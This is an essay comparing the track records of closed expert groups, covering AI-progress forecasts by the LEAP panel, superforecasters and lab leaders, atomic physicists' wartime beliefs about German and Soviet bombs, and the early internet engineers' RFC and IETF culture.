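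Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in Grace's first survey, conducted in 2016 with 352 researchers, with what AI could do about six years later. It concluded overall that the researchers had got the pace "just right". In later surveys, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, even though the headline date for human-level AI moved earlier.

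### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants waited years for their first results. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has also surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the panel raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs most. At first they most often answered that AI would matter about as much as a leading technology of its decade, such as the credit card. By spring they most often answered that it would be the technology of the century, like electricity. But 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-point scale, while 15% raised their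 answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Superforecasters were the group most cautious about AI, and most surprised by it, in the 2022 tournament, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

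AI has progressed faster than several of LEAP's forecasts predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030, though the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. In spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage software tasks about three and a half hours long, at 80% reliability, by the end of the year. The Anthropic model that METR reported on during the survey had already almost reached that level.

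Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members but still underestimated how fast AI would improve. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his misses, and neither depends on belonging to a closed group. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress as adding points to a score rather than multiplying it. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a later step of the same size takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

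### The Millennium Prize problems

The most striking miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The experts' median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

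Other groups' forecasts were no bolder. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) used stricter criteria, requiring the AI to work alone and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

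On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

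One in ten of the events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance should happen, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. If two such events were independent, both would happen one time in a hundred. These two were not independent, because the same advances in AI made both proofs possible, and the forecasts are being discussed only because the problems were solved. Still, together with the programming and FrontierMath results, the two misses suggest that the panel was too cautious and not just unlucky.

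Some panelists also gave low numbers because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made the 2027 date almost impossible to meet. If the question depends on the prize rules, "no" could still be the correct answer for 2027, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

The panelists' written reasons show whom they trusted. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was 12 to 18 months away from solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts usually ignored this or dismissed it as company talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was roughly right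 about the problem and the date, but a rival company solved it, after 20 months. In this case, trusting an insider with an obvious interest worked better than trusting a distinguished outsider.

Private information did not guarantee foresight, however. OpenAI tried its new model on all six open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

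### A question about the panel itself

A flaw in one LEAP question made its result hard to interpret. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and it first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

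A second reader worked out the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Under the scoring rule that LEAP used, her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Anyone who read her 36% as a probability of rapid progress would think her much bolder than she is.

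The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the unusual question on the grounds that they will be able to score it in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also argued that the mistake, which concerned one of 18 questions, had little effect on the report's main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. But rewording the report cannot establish how the panelists understood the question when they answered. One of them, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

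Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and the correction did not address this. Bouchard gave that scenario less than one chance in a thousand by the end of 2030. If the least ambitious option on a list is already ambitious, it may bias everyone's answers towards faster progress.

### Forecasts from the labs and their circle

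There is less evidence on how well lab staff and safety researchers forecast, because few of their forecasts come with both a date and a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also observes that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so no single score can represent all insiders.

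The best-known predictions from industry look poor. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
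- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025. The website deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one success in five is weak evidence of how accurate a typical insider is. The website also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true late. Alex Cloud's switch from writing code to instructing Claude is only one researcher's experience, but it suggests that Amodei was more mistaken about the date than about the direction of change.

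Todd compared a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and reached a conclusion more favourable to the labs. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it slightly. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. But Todd belongs to the community he was assessing, and a period of unusually fast progress makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more accurate.

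Hassabis's forecast fits Todd's rule. If the same delay applied to Amodei's January 2025 forecast for 2026 or 2027, AI that surpasses almost all humans could arrive as late as 2033. A government that planned for 2027 would then have been badly misled, though less so than one that planned for 2050. Nobody knows whether a rule based on forecasts made a few months ahead holds for a milestone this large.

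Insiders who don't work at the AI companies have sometimes been too cautious about revenue. The *AI 2027* scenario projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion at that point. Superforecasters also guessed too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

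An online survey about AI in 2025, discussed on LessWrong, shows how much a single piece of news can improve forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were much higher. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% and an actual score of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

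### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who use a technology every day can also be wrong about what it does for them. In a trial published in July 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers as they completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools (abstract reproduced in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach 2026).

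METR collected predictions beforehand, and even people who knew AI programming tools very well did not foresee the slowdown. Such mistakes matter for timelines because some forecasters rely on programmers' own estimates. For instance, Kokotajlo drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff to calculate how fast AI's boost to programming was growing.

The slowdown may not have lasted. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both ranges include no effect.

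METR thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Belief in AI thus kept enthusiasts out of a trial that could have tested their claims, and the trial probably understated how much AI helped them.

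### What accuracy about AI's abilities leaves open

A closed group can predict AI's capabilities better than outsiders and still be wrong about its timing, social effects or dangers. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right, although many badly underestimated the models.

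One superforecaster, interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, compared AI's capabilities to a battery that is charging up but will discharge more slowly, because regulations have to change city by city. Someone with this view could accept every insider forecast about benchmarks and still expect ordinary life to change slowly.

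Forecasts of danger are even harder to check. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Suppose an insider gives dangerously capable AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 40%. An outsider puts the same two chances at 40% and 2%, for a total of 0.8%. If the AI arrives by 2035, the insider will have made the better forecast of its abilities, but its arrival alone will not show whether 50% or 2% was the better estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

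More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a subject of study, will by then affirm that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, though both groups thought this very unlikely.

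## Atomic physicists, 1939 to 1949: the German bomb and the Soviet bomb

It may take decades to learn whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are right, but historians can already compare what atomic physicists expected between 1939 and 1949 with what happened. These physicists were a close group, and many leaders of the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, had studied in Germany, some under the same teachers as the colleagues who stayed there. Those who warned in 1939 that a bomb might be possible were right. But physicists in America and Britain wrongly believed that Germany was ahead of them, and German physicists wrongly believed that nobody could build a bomb during the war. Most American experts later expected the first Soviet bomb at least a year after it actually came.

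All three beliefs concerned nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which can run steadily in a reactor or explosively in a bomb. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium is produced from natural uranium in a reactor.

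### The belief that Germany was ahead

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. They warned that uranium might be used to build extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had taken over.

By the summer of 1942 American physicists had more reason to fear a German bomb, and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, calls their fear reasonable. German research seemed to have started well before the American programme. Germany had captured a Norwegian plant that produced heavy water, a useful material for reactors, and probably a large stock of uranium ore in Belgium. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most admired physicist, had turned down several American job offers in 1939, and his friends concluded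 that he would serve his country. The Americans' own progress also frightened them, because they reasoned that if they could build a bomb, Germany could too.

This was good evidence that Germany might try to build a bomb. There was almost no evidence of how far it had got, so the physicists estimated its progress from their own. In June 1942 the chemist Harold Urey assumed that the Germans were as efficient as the Americans and had started a year earlier, and concluded that they could have a plant for separating uranium-235 by the summer of 1943. Eugene Wigner worked from American production plans and reached a similar date. Arthur Compton, who led the early work on the American bomb, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. The three eminent scientists agreed, but their estimates all depended on the American timetable, so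 their errors were correlated.

Some of the direct evidence was a rumour. In September 1941 a friend told Szilard that, according to a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer, the Germans had a chain reaction going. Szilard passed this on to Compton on 1 June 1942. Six weeks later Compton wrote of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had made the chain reaction work, and guessed that it had been running for two or three months. He was probably repeating the same rumour, but Szilard had heard it months before Compton's estimated start date, so Compton may have had another source. The information was false, as Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction during the war. By the end of 1942, some scientists in Chicago had sent their families to the country for fear of a radioactive attack at Christmas.

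Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, tried to find German bomb plants by looking for unusual demand for electricity. He found no such demand, but decided that the existing German grid could supply a plant unnoticed. He was probably right, because the largest user of electricity in the American programme would have needed only about 1% of Germany's supply. Finding nothing was therefore weak evidence that Germany had no bomb plants. In December 1942 Bush told the government that "almost no real information" was available. He still guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, much as his colleagues had in June.

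German physics journals offered better evidence. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) counts some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. In Britain, the refugee physicist Rudolf Peierls studied this literature and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. He and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, wrote a fairly calm report on the literature in August 1942. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the American project, drew a similar inference from a German paper on uranium in March 1944, but cautioned that the paper could be a deliberate deception.

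British intelligence may have known even more. Harry Lustig, in a letter published by the American Physical Society, cites good evidence that Paul Rosbaud, a German science editor, told MI6 in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb. MI6 has refused to confirm or deny having a file on the matter. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference talk summary, acknowledges that the main published account of Rosbaud's work is thinly documented.

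Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) goes further and argues that Britain could have prevented the atomic age by sharing what it knew. Part of the argument is that by mid-1942 Norway's heavy water was going only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested that German work was still experimental. But American work was also still at the laboratory stage that summer, so the shipments were poor evidence of what Germany would do next.

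Germany never started a bomb programme, according to Popp and his co-authors. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the uranium project, which continued as small-scale research. The project's total wartime budget was about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

The fear of a German bomb therefore came mainly from a shared method of estimation, and partly from a rumour that came to seem more authoritative as it spread. There is little sign of an information cascade, because hardly anyone had contrary evidence to set aside. Selection by belief may have contributed, since refugees from Hitler had more reason than most physicists to fear a German bomb and to work on an Allied one, but Compton and Bush were just as worried and were not refugees.

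### Alsos, and the scientist who left

In 1943 the government put General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, in charge of atomic intelligence. His Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German laboratories, papers and physicists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Houghton credits Groves's organisation with persuading American leaders who had firmly believed in German superiority that they were wrong. They changed their minds once they had good evidence, so reputational lock-in cannot have done much to sustain the belief itself.

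The project continued anyway, but Joseph Rotblat left it. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, to help deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, explains why he left. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. He also came to think that the Germans could not be about to finish first, since the Americans were taking so long. He stayed because, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

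Rotblat writes that the colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He based this on conversations before and after he left, because the security service forbade him to discuss his reasons at the time and he had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

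Only one of these motives, the fear for careers, is reputational lock-in, and it kept people at work without changing what they believed about Germany. Senior officials had reputations at stake too. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation in which he said that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Byers also recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman later admitted, rather ruefully, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Correcting the false belief about Germany did little to change the project, because people had found other reasons to finish it.

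### Was it reasonable to act on the fear?

A false belief can still be a good reason to act if the danger is large and the precaution is cheap. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the American programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, about nine days of the country's war spending. Suppose leaders had thought a German bomb only 5% likely, and expected that facing one without a bomb of their own would lengthen the war by a year. The expected loss would have been about 18 days of war spending, twice the cost of the project, not counting lives lost.

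A German bomb was physically possible. Popp and his co-authors think Germany might barely have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. The decision to start the Manhattan Project therefore still looks sound, even though most of the estimates behind it were wrong.

The same argument also favours spending more on finding out the truth. Ord is surprised by how little the United States and Britain spied on the German programme, given how much they feared it. A few good sources in 1942 would have cost almost nothing compared with the factories the project needed. After November 1944, fear of Germany no longer justified continuing the project, and the case for the bomb had to rest on Japan or the Soviet Union.

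Acting on the fear of a German bomb, which did not exist, also helped to bring about a Soviet one, a harm that the calculation leaves out. Soviet spies reported in early 1942 that the Americans, the British and the Germans were all working on a bomb, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme that year. It did so again after Hiroshima proved that such a bomb worked. The Soviet Union might have built a bomb later in any case.

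### What the German physicists believed

The German physicists judged their own prospects better than those of their rivals. By June 1942 they had decided that separating uranium-235 was too difficult in wartime and had turned to reactors for powering ships. According to Popp and his co-authors, they were right about Germany, since separating uranium-235 took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. But the Germans hardly explored the plutonium route. The introduction and conclusion of the army's February 1942 review praised the idea, but the technical chapters contained no work on it.

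Their belief that they led the field was reasonable at first. In the summer of 1942, experimental reactors in Leipzig and Chicago were at roughly the same stage. The Americans then moved far ahead, and by December they had a working reactor containing more than 350 tonnes of graphite. Germany had also fallen behind in equipment. In 1939, nine of the world's 14 working cyclotrons, the machines that could make the first traces of plutonium, were in the United States. Germany did not complete one until shortly before the end of the war.

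After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of its leading nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first did not believe the bomb was atomic. That night he suggested that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, many times more than it actually did, but about a week later he gave his colleagues a far better estimate.

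Historians disagree about what the transcripts mean. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, attributes Heisenberg's ignorance to temporary confusion and thinks the scientists did as much as their resources allowed. Popp and his co-authors reply that the scientists never tried to build a bomb, and that Heisenberg had never calculated its critical mass, the minimum amount of material for an explosive chain reaction. Heisenberg's quick improvement fits Popp's view somewhat better. It shows that he could do the calculation, but if he had already done it carefully, he would probably have remembered that the answer was nowhere near a ton.

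The idea that the Germans had nearly succeeded has also lasted. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment did not sustain a chain reaction, yet as late as 2005 a CIA historian wrote that he had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

Walther Bothe's graphite measurement is the subject of a smaller version of the dispute. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Bothe and a colleague in Heidelberg measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and found that it absorbed so many that a graphite reactor would have to be enormous or would not work at all. Germany therefore relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Ord treats the measurement as an error and a surprisingly important obstacle. Popp and his co-authors consider it correct, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite.

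Both accounts can be partly right. A correct measurement of impure graphite misleads anyone who applies it to graphite in general. Purer graphite might have helped the Germans, but it would not have given them a bomb. Germany produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while a fairly small American reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes. Heavy water was also slow to produce. At the Norwegian plant's best rate of 180 kilograms a month, Germany would have needed almost three years to collect as much as the first American heavy-water reactor used.

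Of the three mechanisms, a cascade behind a trusted first speaker best fits the German mistake. The other physicists left the theory of the bomb to Heisenberg, who gave it half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. But his colleagues don't seem to have looked for evidence of their own, so they had none to set aside, as people in a cascade do. Persecution had also driven away people who might have corrected him, though it selected them by ancestry and politics rather than by their beliefs about the bomb. In 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Peierls and Otto Frisch, worked out in a few days how a uranium bomb could function. As for lock-in, Popp and his co-authors admit that nobody can know whether caution towards the Nazi regime held the physicists back.

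### How well physicists estimated the bomb

Physicists on the Allied side predicted the effects of a bomb better than its cost. The first published estimate of the critical mass, by Francis Perrin in Paris in 1939, was 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a layer around it to reflect neutrons. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls realized that a bomb using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would need far less, and suggested a pound or two. Britain's secret MAUD committee settled on 10 kilograms in July 1941 and predicted an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice the minimum its design needed, and its explosion was about four times as powerful as the committee had predicted.

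The committee also thought that a plant making ten such bombs a year would cost $20 million. According to Ord, the American plants cost more than 40 times as much, and running them cost about 70 times as much per bomb as the committee had expected. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, instead overestimated the effort. He said in 1939 that building a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory, but the American project employed about 0.2% of the country's workers at its peak.

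Shortly before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, the physicists still disagreed about how powerful the explosion would be. Scientists at Los Alamos each bet a dollar on the result. Norman Ramsey chose zero, Oppenheimer 300 tons of TNT, Hans Bethe 8,000 and Edward Teller 45,000. The result was about 21,000 tons. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, but he had arrived late and reportedly took the only number left. If no two people could choose the same number, they could not copy each other's guesses, so the wide range does not show that they avoided deferring to one another in their normal work.

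Groves had seen physicists badly underestimate the cost of an industrial project, so he had good reason to distrust them after the war when they said that the Soviet Union would soon catch up.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After Hiroshima, the United States needed to know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the forecasts of generals, scientists and politicians, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those of intelligence analysts. A committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck had already made a forecast in the Franck Report, which they sent to the government in June 1945 to argue against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The committee thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

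| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
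| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| CIA analysts | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| CIA analysts | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
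| **First Soviet test** | | **29 August 1949** |

The Franck committee's forecast came closest, but forecasts ranged from 1947 to beyond 1970, so someone was likely to be right by luck. The committee also wanted international control of atomic weapons, and predicting an early Soviet bomb helped its case. Even so, Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates, and so to be more wrong.

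Groves knew more secrets than anyone. He knew how much industry a bomb required, and that an American and British trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Both facts mattered, and the shortage of uranium did slow the Soviets down. But uranium had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it, and it later proved fairly plentiful. Groves also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do under normal circumstances, but Stalin could force it to concentrate on the bomb however much civilians suffered, and could take factories from the countries his army occupied.

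The physicists who expected a Soviet bomb by 1951 did better partly by luck. They knew that Soviet scientists could solve the physics, but industry and uranium were the harder problems. They also did not account for espionage, which historians often estimate saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without espionage, the first test might have come in late 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it.

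The CIA's analysts had direct evidence that their forecast was wrong. From December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany was making very pure calcium, which chemists could use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts compared this with pre-war geological surveys, decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for such a programme, and concluded that the programme was not going well.

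They should have doubted the surveys more. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that Soviet uranium reserves were much larger than estimated, and that calcium shipments on this scale were 20 times as likely in that case as otherwise. After hearing about Bitterfeld, they should have raised that chance to about 69%. In July 1948 they raised their estimate of the reserves, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date. They last repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

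Several of these analysts had worked in Manhattan Project intelligence, and they used the American programme as their model for the Soviet one, just as Urey and Wigner had for Germany's. This method made the German programme look too fast in 1942 and helped to make the Soviet one look too slow in 1947. The analysts' shared experience explains their error better than selection for their beliefs does, since nobody seems to have hired them for expecting a late bomb.

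Their failure to revise the date looks like reputational lock-in, but there are other explanations. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked for the agency at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have been less comfortable with reports from secret agents than with geological data. Gordin gives a clearer example of interests affecting forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet bomb, and the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, favoured a late one.

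There was no obvious cascade either. Many people said "five years", but Gordin shows that they had different reasons and often meant different things, such as a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. An outsider would therefore have been wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation. Some also kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the date they expected kept getting later.

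### What secrecy did to correction

Secrecy can stop an enemy from correcting its mistakes, as it may have done with graphite. Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish evidence that graphite could work in a reactor. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have tested a purer sample. But Soviet physicists published correct figures in an American journal in 1940, and no one in Germany seems to have noticed. The British had made the same mistake about graphite and learned of it from the Americans.

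The British also helped the Americans. For about two years American scientists considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled. The British MAUD committee had solved this problem, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed its report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only because Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

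Secrecy also made it harder to learn the truth about Germany. In 1942 Bethe and Victor Weisskopf heard that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich and considered sending someone to talk to him. The visitor's questions would have revealed the Allied project, so they proposed kidnapping Heisenberg instead, but the military rejected the plan. The army also tried to limit discussion inside the project by ordering younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, though they organised discussions anyway. Rotblat's colleagues could not learn why he had left, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider their own reasons for staying.

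After the war, classification rules and mutual mistrust prevented American agencies from combining what they knew about the Soviet programme. The uranium monopoly was secret, so few outsiders could question what Groves inferred from it. Soviet spies had obtained about 10,000 pages on the Western programmes, so the Soviet government already had information that secrecy kept from many American forecasters.

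It is less clear how well secrecy worked against Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that the American project stayed secret, since the Germans may have heard of it and not believed the reports.

Outsiders can also learn from what a group hides. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government released an official account of the project that left out the most sensitive details but mistakenly included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. The government removed the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the missing sentence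 and understood that the problem was important.

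## Early internet engineers: open standards and a false growth figure

Unlike the atomic physicists, who worked in secret, the engineers who built the internet published almost everything they designed. They were right about how to connect the world's computers when governments and most large computer firms backed a rival plan. But one of their companies started a false claim about the growth of internet traffic, and the engineers who knew it was false did not correct it in public. Writers close to the engineers went on to predict how the internet would change governments and the economy, and many of those predictions failed.

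The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, created in 1969 to link computers at universities and research institutes. It was the first network to use packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks and sends each one separately. In Flanagan's *Fifty Years of RFCs*, Steve Crocker recalls that a few graduate students and staff from the network's first four sites began designing its protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. They kept expecting someone senior to arrive and take over, but nobody did.

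In April 1969 Crocker started a series of numbered memos to record the group's ideas. He was afraid of seeming to claim authority that the group didn't have, so he called them Requests for Comments (RFCs). Anyone could write one, and nothing in them was official. When one member's institution wanted to review his memos before he sent them out, Crocker declared that they were not publications, which solved the problem. The group was otherwise about as closed as today's AI insiders. Its members met regularly, and nearly all depended on US government money.

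### Running code as a test

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, first met in 1986. David Clark of MIT put its creed on a slide in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992): "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Members soon wore it on T-shirts, according to a 1995 Wired article archived by Elon University.

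Rough consensus means that the group must address every objection but need not satisfy everyone who raises one. Five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, according to a section heading in a later RFC on the idea (listed in Bmann Consulting's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*). If the hundred are repeating an objection that the group has already answered, their number adds no weight to it. The rule therefore gives some protection against cascades.

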